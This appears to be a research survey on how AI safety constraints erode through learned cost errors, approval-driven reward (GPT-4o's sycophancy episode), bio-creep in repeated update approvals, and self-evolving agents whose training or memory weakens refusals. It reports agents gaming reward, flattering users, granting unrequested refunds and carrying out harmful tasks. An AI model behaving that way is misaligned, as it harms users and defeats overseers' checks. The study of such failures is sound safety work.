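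Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, count prediction errors, which a robot can observe at every step, instead of waiting for accidents. Their filter, ACoFi, has a learned value function like the quadcopter's, except that higher values mean safer. It predicts the value of each action and computes an updated value after the next observation. It counts an error when the prediction exceeds the updated value by more than the current margin. Errors widen the margin, and correct predictions let it shrink, eventually to zero. A backup policy takes over whenever the predicted value of the next action does not clear a threshold that includes the margin.

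Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles, using 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each version.

| Filter | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 0.2 | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

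The adjustable threshold was therefore safer here than a fixed one, because it could tighten as well as relax. But the learned value function determined which steps counted as unsafe, so neither the filter nor the score would reveal its errors about a danger. Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee as soft. With a target of 0.2, up to about a fifth of the task policy's steps may break the learned safety condition in the long run.

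*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how the error signal can fail. Cao and Bansal trained a simulated car's world model on ordinary ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. After the car entered the zone, ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps, the threshold did not tighten, and the car crashed. The value function had learned from the same faulty model that supplied its updated values, so the score measured only whether the function was consistent with that model.

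Cao and Bansal's alternative compares the state the model predicted with the state it infers from the next camera image. It then judges an action by the worst state within the recent range of error. This range also shrinks, but only when observations confirm the predictions. They tested the method on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When camera images arrived late, it rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. The method still has no formal safety guarantee, and it can react only after the model has made a visible error.

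### How a search for reward finds errors

A learned cost can be right on average and still mislead a policy that searches for reward. Suppose a robot can pass a person in five ways, and its constraint permits any pass with an estimated danger of at most 0.08. Danger here is the probability that the robot could not have stopped in time.

| Pass | Reward | True danger | Learned danger | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
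| A | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | +0.01 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| D | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| E | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

The errors add up to zero. The constraint permits A, B and D, and the policy picks D because D earns the most reward. D's true danger is nearly twice the limit, and the right choice was B. D is the only one of the three unsafe passes that the constraint wrongly permits, but the robot now makes it every time.

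A more thorough search makes the problem worse. If many passes have the same reward and true danger, the policy will choose the one with the lowest estimated danger. If the errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the chosen estimate is too low by 0.046 on average with 10 passes to choose from, and by 0.097 with 1,000.

The constraint has not eroded yet in this example, because it has not changed. But if the nightly update learns only from injuries, and one dangerous pass in 100 injures someone, the estimated danger of D will fall from 0.07 towards 0.0015, and similar passes may also be permitted.

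Raising the penalty does not help if the learned cost of an unsafe action is 0. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves this with a two-action example. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost limit is 0. The training data did not contain the rare unsafe event, so the learned cost of both actions is 0. The policy therefore takes the unsafe action. The system correctly measures that the real cost exceeds the limit, and raises the penalty weight λ after every round, without bound. But λ multiplies a learned cost of 0, so the unsafe action still scores 1 and the safe one 0, and the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action.

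Experiments suggest that such errors matter in practice. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training, even where a safe optimal policy exists. Adding an intrinsic cost to the estimate significantly reduced the violations. The *Road Runner* agent that waited in a corner to die had also found a gap in its overseer's training, and language-model agents can pick up reward shortcuts from their own memories. These results come from simulated agents in training, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it defeats a constraint in a deployed system.

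A search for reward can also help repair a constraint, if something reliable corrects the constraint. When a system learns its constraint from demonstrations, as in the method of Kim and colleagues, it has reason to close each gap the policy finds, because the expert did not use that gap. Once the system is deployed without new demonstrations, the policy can keep finding gaps, but the expert's behaviour no longer shows which ones to close.

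The same idea gives a stricter test of a learned constraint. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) train a policy under the learned constraint and count how often it violates the true one. Some of their tasks are designed to reward the policy for moving towards the forbidden region. In one, a pendulum earns more on the side where it must not go too far. In the five-pass example, every pass would be unsafe by this test, while counting wrongly permitted cases would give one in three.

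One remedy is to use a pessimistic estimate of the cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) computes an upper bound on the cost of continuing and switches to an existing safe policy before the bound reaches the limit. If the bounds are valid, the expected cost stays within the limit. In the example, adding a margin of 0.05 to every estimate would block D but also B, leaving the robot with A and a reward of 1.0 instead of 1.2. An engineer who sees only the lost reward will be tempted to shrink the margin, as with SafeOpt's norm bound.

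### Users' approval as a reward

Developers can also change the reward itself. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the model's norm against it was a tendency that training had produced, rather than a formal safe set with an explicit boundary between permitted and forbidden answers.

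OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release of a new model version, which began on 24 April and was complete the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

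OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

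This can happen without anyone changing the norm. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer scores 1 − 0.5*w* and the flattering one 0.8 + 0.1*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. These numbers are invented, since the account does not give the real weights. Raising *w* has the same effect as lowering λ, because the penalty for flattery remains but counts for less.

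OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they had not been told to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, a familiar dilemma in organisations under production pressure. It released the model and later called that the wrong decision.

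More fundamentally, the user trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty would probably do well in the trial. ACoFi had a similar problem in the slippery zone, where the value function and the check on it had the same error.

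Each rating also records a reaction to a single answer. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still finds the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both views are plausible, since users can often tell when an answer is broken but are poor judges of one that harms them by pleasing them. Warehouse staff who rated the robot might likewise report every time it blocked an aisle, yet approve of fast passes that brought their bins sooner.

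The case shows that an update that includes user feedback can pass every formal check and still weaken a trained norm. However, OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not report the effect of removing only the thumbs data, so that data may have been the main cause or only one of several. The loosening also came from a single release, which OpenAI reversed within days, so it does not show that constraints slip steadily under commercial pressure.

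OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. A sycophancy test would probably have caught the April update, but not a new reward signal that weakened some other norm. To catch that, OpenAI would have to rely on testers again feeling that something is slightly off.

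## Can many small approved updates add up to a large loosening?

OpenAI reversed its April update within days because that single release had weakened a norm so much. Smaller changes are harder to notice. A developer might approve an update because it is only slightly worse than the current version, then approve the next one for the same reason, and so on for years. Drug researchers know this problem from *non-inferiority trials*, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one.

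### How "not much worse" adds up

A slightly weaker drug can be worth approving if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Before comparing it with the old drug in a trial, researchers choose a *margin*, the largest loss of benefit they will accept. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that the new drug should typically keep at least half of the old drug's effect and that the loss should be clinically acceptable. If these two requirements give different margins, researchers should use the narrower one.

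The trouble starts when the new drug becomes the standard of comparison for the next trial. If every drug keeps only half of its predecessor's effect, the third replacement keeps an eighth of the original effect. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe this cycle of decline, known as *bio-creep*. If each approval allows a loss of up to ε compared with the previous version, then *n* approvals guarantee only that

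$$m(f_n)\ \ge\ m(f_0)-n\varepsilon$$

where *m* measures performance, *f*₀ is the first version and *f*ₙ the latest. One remedy, which *A victim of its own progress* recommends for migraine drugs, is to base the margin partly on the original trials against placebo.

Poorly run trials make bio-creep more likely. If 10 per cent of patients take the other group's drug, the two groups look more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*.

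Software developers can also use a test that looks like a non-inferiority test but protects much less. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which an update lowers a score by 0.20, the largest acceptable loss (the margin) is 0.05, and the measured change has a standard error of 0.10. A developer would release this update 56 per cent of the time under a rule that blocks updates only when the data show a loss beyond the margin, but 0.08 per cent of the time under a rule that requires evidence that the loss is within it. The ratchet described earlier used the weaker kind of rule, because it loosened the constraint whenever it had detected no harm.

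### Six approval policies

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates bio-creep in diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. It measures *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients the software flags, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. For a safety constraint, sensitivity would be the share of unsafe actions it blocks, and specificity the share of safe actions it permits. The paper counts an update as acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 0.05 and at least one rises.

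They compared six policies. One approved every update and one never updated. Two tested each update at the 5 per cent level, one against the last approved version and the other against the first. The last two, called aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, compared each update with every version approved so far and limited errors across the whole series of tests.

In the first simulation, the developer kept proposing updates that lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which measure fell. A company might do this unintentionally while making its software simpler or cheaper. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates leave both measures 0.0125 lower. After 20 approvals, both are lower by 10 × 0.0125 = 0.125, so a sensitivity of 0.79 has fallen to about 0.66. The rule would also allow a much faster decline: if each update lowered one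 measure by almost 0.05 and barely improved the other, 20 approvals could lower both by nearly 0.5.

Bio-creep occurred consistently under the policy that compared updates only with the last approved version. Over 200 steps, that policy approved about nine updates, while average sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and average specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. The three policies that also compared updates with the first version approved only about one update each, and both measures ended within about 0.01 of their starting values. A second update was not acceptable because it would have left both measures below those of the first version.

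More test data would not have solved the problem. A true loss of 0.025 is within a margin of 0.05, and a larger test makes this easier to prove, so better measurement can speed up bio-creep.

For each simulation, the table shows how many bad approvals each policy made in the worst 15-step window, averaged over 50 runs. An approval counts as bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for at least one previously approved version.

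| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall | Growing data | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every update | – | 15.00 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Compare with the last version | 1.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.06 | 6.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| aACP-BAC | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| aACP-BABR | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Never update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feng and colleagues left out one figure because approving every update in a steady decline always ends with useless software.

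Comparing each update with the first version worked badly in the "rise and fall" simulation, where the proposed versions improved for 15 steps, then alternately got worse and better for ten steps at a time. The first version had a sensitivity of only 0.697, so once the software had improved, a much worse update could still pass. This policy approved about 42 updates and ended at a sensitivity of 0.749, compared with 0.801 for the policy that compared updates with the last version and 0.799 for the two with error control. A warehouse robot might have the same problem if its first constraint permitted 20 per cent of unsafe passes and a later one only 2 per cent, because comparison with the first version would let the rate climb to 25 per cent.

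Comparing each new version with every earlier one avoids both problems. If the tests make no errors, neither measure can fall more than 0.05 below the highest value it has reached, however many updates the developer makes.

### Errors from repeated tests

Bio-creep can happen even if every test result is correct. Repeated testing adds the risk that an unacceptable update will pass by chance. If a developer proposes 20 updates that are each barely unacceptable, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

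The aACP-BAC policy therefore works with an error budget, which in the simulations was an expected 0.2 bad approvals per 15-step window. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. With one test per step, each test can use an error level of only about 0.013, instead of 0.05. If the window were infinitely long, the policy would never recover any of its budget and would eventually be unable to approve anything.

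Comparing an update with many earlier versions uses no more of the error budget than a single comparison. The policy makes the comparisons in order, from the oldest version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad update can get through only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, which has a probability of at most the significance level of a single test.

The aACP-BABR policy can also earn budget by finding a version that is clearly better than the previous benchmark. Approval alone earns nothing, because a developer could otherwise collect budget by switching back and forth between two versions that are each an acceptable replacement for the other.

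This protection slows down good updates. In the "growing data" simulation, the developer kept retraining the same model on more data. Nearly all the policies ended with a specificity of about 0.955, but the average over the whole run was 0.928 for approving everything, 0.879 for comparison with the last version and 0.858 for the two policies with error control. Feng and colleagues concluded that a fully automatic policy cannot both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

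*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) divides a fixed error budget over an unlimited series of updates, giving update *k* a share proportional to 1/*k*². With a total budget of 0.05, the first update gets about 0.03 and the hundredth about 0.000003. The data a test needs grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by its share, so the hundredth test needs about 3.6 times as much as the first. The budget limits wrong verdicts, but the developer chooses how much loss each test tolerates. If each test compares an update with the current version and tolerates a loss of 0.01, 20 correct approvals could still add up to a loss of 0.2.

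*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tested AI systems that keep revising how they analyse studies and should have an error rate of at most 0.05. When developers deployed revisions without validation, or checked only that they were an improvement, every run included versions that exceeded this rate. Continual validation against a fixed error level prevented this in the main tests, and the highest rate in 690 scenarios outside the validation grid was 0.058. But with 100,000 simulated datasets per scenario, validation rejected 17 valid updates and achieved only 74 per cent of the best possible statistical power, compared with 82 per cent with 500,000 datasets.

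### When the population changes

All these comparisons assume a version that was better last year is still better today. Feng and colleagues also simulated updates that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The aACP-BAC policy approved some of them at the wrong moment and had an average sensitivity of 0.687, compared with 0.712 for never updating.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a policy that learns from recent results how readily to approve updates. The software may abstain from a prediction, for example by leaving the case to a doctor, and each abstention counts as a fixed loss. If losses run from 0 to 1, an abstention counts as 0.10 and the margin is 0.05, the expected average loss is at most 0.15. This limit does not depend on any earlier version, so it does not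 weaken as updates accumulate.

The proof requires a known limit on how much the population can change from one step to the next, like TVSafeOpt's bound on changing conditions. It also requires a representative sample of cases with known outcomes at every step. Feng therefore excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment.

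### What American manufacturers fix in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise future updates to a medical device through a *predetermined change control plan*. A law of December 2022 set the rules for these plans, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

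The first part of the plan describes each planned change. The second is a protocol that specifies how the manufacturer will collect and separate the data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update to users, including the statistical tests and pass criteria. The third assesses the benefits and risks. An update that follows the authorised plan needs no new submission to the FDA. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update, although it may test again if it traces the failure to a cause outside the plan. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that the guidance is not binding and the plans are optional.

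The guidance does address cumulative decline. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, and describe the combined effect of all planned changes. In one example, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms if its sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. This limit would have stopped the steady decline in the first simulation.

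It would not necessarily prevent the "rise and fall" problem, because a device that has improved a lot could lose those gains in small steps while staying close enough to the original. The appendix includes a question about how the manufacturer will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version", which could include the best one so far, but the guidance does not require a comparison with every version. It also sets no general margin or total error budget, although it includes a question about how manufacturers will prevent bias from repeated use of the same test data.

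The reference version can also change. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that preceded any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission, manufacturers can use it as the reference for other devices. Bio-creep could therefore continue from one clearance to the next, though more slowly and with an FDA review each time. Each review covers the device's current performance, but the FDA does not intend to reassess changes that followed the plan.

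Experience with devices that learn continuously was limited when the guidance came out. Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the FDA had authorised change control plans but no adaptive AI devices. China does not allow devices to learn during use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A manufacturer there may retrain a model on new data without a new submission if its performance does not differ significantly from that of the last registered version. Comparing each update with that fixed version helps prevent bio-creep, but a harmful update can pass more easily when the test is small, because a small test is less likely to find a significant difference.

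### When failures are rare

A margin that makes sense for a diagnostic program can be far too wide for a safety constraint. A margin of 0.05 would allow the robot's false admissions to rise from 2 to 7 per cent, as in the earlier example, even if each update were compared with the first version.

A narrower margin requires many more test cases. Suppose the old and new constraints are equally safe but disagree on 2 per cent of the unsafe cases, half in each direction. With the robot's 400 unsafe cases, a test at the 5 per cent level needs a margin of at least about 1.8 percentage points to have an 80 per cent chance of approving the new constraint. That margin would let the false-admission rate nearly double. A margin of 0.5 points would require about 5,000 unsafe cases. Relying on accident records is even less practical. By the rule of three, showing that the accident rate is below 1 in 100,000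 would take about 300,000 accident-free passes for each update.

An overall rate can also hide a severe failure in one group of cases. If 5 per cent of the unsafe cases happen at blind corners, an update could permit all of them and raise the overall rate by only 0.05. *Pay Only for Disagreement* therefore offers separate tests for different groups of cases, each with a share of the error budget. But only 20 of the robot's 400 cases would be at blind corners, which is too few to test against a narrow margin.

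The rule that one measure must improve also works differently for a constraint, because managers notice false blocks every day but false admissions only after an accident. They are therefore likely to favour updates that permit more. A policy that compares each update only with the previous version could approve 20 updates that each permit another 2.5 per cent of unsafe actions in exchange for fewer false blocks. The constraint would then permit an additional 50 per cent of unsafe actions. A separate, much narrower margin for false admissions would slow this down, but many harmless updates would then fail for lack of evidence.

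Diagnostic software can collect new test cases as it operates, but engineers can't observe the outcomes of actions that a constraint blocks, so they have to rely more on a frozen reference set. Even if nobody trains on that set, developers learn something about it each time they see a test result. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) discusses a remedy in which tests report only coarse results and each update must meet a stricter threshold. If a test reports only pass or fail, ten tests have 1,024 possible sequences of results, which limits how many different updates the developer could propose in response. The standard correction is too strict when most updates are beneficial or closely resemble each other. The paper's own methods take these similarities into account and approve substantially more good updates at the same error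 rate.

Engineers can also examine the individual cases that changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions of a language-model system produce different types of outcome for the same request, such as when one answers it and the other passes it to a human. If each of 20 updates changes the type of outcome for 1 per cent of requests, the first and last versions could differ on up to 20 per cent. Running both versions on the same requests would show these differences, including any unsafe actions that the constraint used to block and now permits.

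## Do language-model agents become less safe as they learn from experience?

The approval policies for medical software rely on someone testing each update before it takes effect, but an agent built on a language model can revise itself after every task without such a test. The agent works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it can learn from its work in two ways. It can train on its own experience, which changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Or it can keep the weights fixed and write notes on past tasks into an external memory, which it consults on similar tasks.

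The constraint in these experiments is usually a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Like GPT-4o's norm against sycophancy, it has no explicit boundary. Researchers measure it by giving the agent a fixed list of harmful requests before and after it learns, and counting how many it carries out. Most papers call the result the "attack success rate", even when there is no attacker, but it is in effect a false-admission rate on a frozen reference set.

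### Learning in the weights

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean harm that results from an agent's self-improvement. One method they tested, Absolute-Zero, trains a single model to invent and solve programming problems. A program runs the code to check the answers, and training rewards the model for correct solutions and for problems it can learn from. The training data contain nothing openly harmful, yet every Absolute-Zero model they tested gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after training than before.

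To follow the decline, the researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters themselves. Every ten steps, up to step 200, they tested each model on the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench test. The share of safe answers fell gradually, although the researchers smoothed the published curves, which could hide a sudden drop. A round of safety training afterwards repaired little of the damage. It raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level.

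Some of these were *base* models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training to refuse anything, so they had weaker constraints to lose than a commercial assistant. Two other results from Shao and colleagues are therefore more informative. A version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, already trained as an assistant, became less safe after it practised planning in simulated environments. An agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it practised on tasks of increasing difficulty, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites. By contrast, the robot models that Hu and colleagues trained kept nearly all their skills.

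Researchers already knew that harmless training data can weaken refusals. Earlier studies had found that as few as ten examples can compromise a model's safety training, and that ordinary harmless datasets can weaken it too. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, asked which examples do the damage. For each example they calculated

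$$G_i=\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i;\theta_0)\rVert_2$$

where θ₀ stands for the model's weights before training and ℒ for its error on request *xᵢ* when the desired answer is *yᵢ*. This *gradient norm* measures how hard the example would push the weights. They then trained two models on 3,000 examples from a harmless collection of 15,000, choosing the examples in three different ways, and measured how many harmful requests each model carried out.

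| Training examples | Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradient norm near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradient norms | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples that change the model most tend to have very short answers, such as classification labels, where the model would have written a paragraph. They look harmless, so a person screening the data for harmful content would keep them. Bach and colleagues suspect that these examples move the model back towards its state before safety training, and models trained on them did give outputs closer to those of the original pretrained model. The evidence on the direction of the change is weaker, with modest correlations that appeared only in the network's last layer.

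Bach and colleagues trained the models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. Qwen2.5 carried out an average of 36.7 per cent of harmful requests over the four stages. Capping the size of every update reduced this only to 31.2 per cent, while leaving out the examples with large gradients reduced it to 10.2 per cent. Leaving out those examples also reduced Llama 3.1's average from 44.2 to 18.3 per cent, with large differences between stages. This method needs no safety labels, so in principle a self-training agent could use it too, with about 51 per cent more computation. But they tested it only on datasets compiled by people, and an agent that invents its own problems may produce a different mix of examples.

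Adding safety to the reward does not reliably solve the problem either. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, where a program scored each run for safety, usefulness or both. They then tested the models on AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful requests that take several steps to carry out. One model's score for harmful behaviour rose from 56.5 to 63.8 out of 100, and the other's from 35.0 to 57.1. This training was a baseline for their own method, so they may have put less effort into tuning it.

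### Learning outside the weights

Shao and colleagues also let a coding agent learn through memory alone. The agent, which ran on the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on a set of 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds and wrote notes on what had worked. They then asked it to write 160 pieces of malicious code. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases with the notes, it tried but wrote code that did not do what was asked.

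However, the two conditions differed in more than the notes. The prompt without notes described the agent only as a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt with notes also included an instruction to learn from earlier successful tasks and reuse their strategies. That instruction might reduce refusals by itself, and a test that paired it with irrelevant notes would have shown by how much. The wording matters, because refusals rose again to 66.9 per cent when Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat the notes as references and make its own decision.

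In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had a customer-service agent deal with simulated customers for 100 rounds and remember how they rated its replies. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. It then began to offer refunds nobody had asked for. OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings, but here a single rating seems to have been enough to cause it.

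The refund experiment illustrates the problem but is a weak measurement of it, because with only ten test requests, each one moves the result by 10 percentage points. The published instructions for the simulated customer who gives the ratings also don't match the experiment well. They describe a drone buyer who gives high marks only to a seller who lies, so it is hard to tell what behaviour the ratings rewarded. Shao and colleagues also gave seven models hand-written memories in which a bad shortcut had usually worked. The models took inappropriate actions in 71.8 per cent of these cases on average, and in none without the memories. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. These results show that models will follow a misleading record, but not how often they would build one themselves.

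An agent can also reorganise how it works. Shao and colleagues let an optimiser rearrange the steps of a coding system to improve its results on harmless problems. The best arrangement wrote three separate answers and picked one. Refusals of malicious requests then fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, even though the model was unchanged. Most of the drop may have come from giving the model three chances to produce an answer that wasn't a refusal. If each answer has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, the answers are independent, and the system picks a refusal only when all three are refusals, it will refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of requests. Real answers to the same request are not independent, but the selection step did tend to prefer the most detailed answer, and a refusal contains little detail.

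### Notes from harmless tasks

The most systematic study of memory is *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models that learned only from harmless tasks. In the offline version, the agent received a fixed set of notes from 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks. In the online version, it added notes after each task. In both, it read the three most relevant notes at every step.

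They then gave the agents harmful tasks from three tests: 100 web browser tasks from BrowserART, 657 web cases from the broader Agent-SafetyBench, and 269 hazardous instructions in a simulated home from SafeAgentBench. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks each agent carried out before and after offline learning.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
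| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

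Claude's rise on BrowserART amounts to six tasks, which could be chance. But all 21 comparisons went in the same direction, which would be very unlikely if the notes had no effect. The average rise was about 12 percentage points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench.

One of the household tasks shows how harmless notes could make an agent less safe. The agent was told to pour water on an alarm clock and turn the clock on. It retrieved notes with advice to focus on the objects it needed, find the target before acting on it, and not worry about a few unnecessary steps. This advice is sensible for fetching a cup, but it is only about finishing the task and doesn't cover when the agent should stop.

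Zhao and colleagues hired three people to examine the cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, half of the cases came from generic procedures and 45 per cent from actions that are dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting something. In the other 5 per cent, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. On the household test, formatting accounted for 26.5 per cent of the cases for GPT-4o and 38.9 per cent for Claude.

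In those formatting cases, the agent had seemed safe because it had failed to produce a usable plan. The notes made it more competent without changing what it was willing to do, so these cases are not really erosion. The agent is still more dangerous to people around it, but its constraint loosened less than the table suggests.

Longer prompts can also make language models behave worse, regardless of their content. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and lengthened the agent's general instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o carried out 51 per cent of the BrowserART tasks with notes from online learning, 38 per cent with the padding and 37 per cent with neither. Claude carried out 22 per cent with the notes and 17 per cent in each of the other two conditions. The three other models they tested showed the same pattern.

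This rules out length as the main cause, but the padding itself could have made the agents more careful, because GPT-4o wrote it as a more detailed version of the instructions, with clarifications and constraints. On the household test, Claude was safer with the padding (26.8 per cent) than with its original prompt (30.1 per cent). Equally long notes about something irrelevant would have been a fairer comparison.

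In the household tests, agents that read seven or nine notes at each step were consistently less safe than those that read one or three, although each note was harmless on its own. Retrieving more notes to make an agent more capable would therefore also make it less cautious.

Deployed agents will sometimes receive harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the online learning and varied what the agent remembered about them. When it stored only successful executions, it carried out more and more harmful tasks. Storing refusals, alone or together with executions, largely prevented this increase, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too often. The hot stove effect also produces excess caution, but from bad outcomes rather than remembered refusals.

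### Does the decline continue?

In the online runs, the agents became less safe early on and then levelled off, and none returned to its original level of safety. Zhao and colleagues continued one run, with Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps. The share of harmful tasks the model carried out on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent, which they describe as a continued decline in safety. But the share seems to have nearly levelled off rather than risen steadily, since the increase is only about 20 of the 657 cases and the same model had already reached 54.2 per cent with the fixed memory.

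A plateau could occur because the agent reads only three notes at a time, however many it stores, so the notes can fill only a limited part of the prompt. Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one. This could explain why the self-trained models in Shao and colleagues' experiments kept declining over 200 steps. But the refund agent shows that memory can also cause harm suddenly, when one bad note matches many later tasks.

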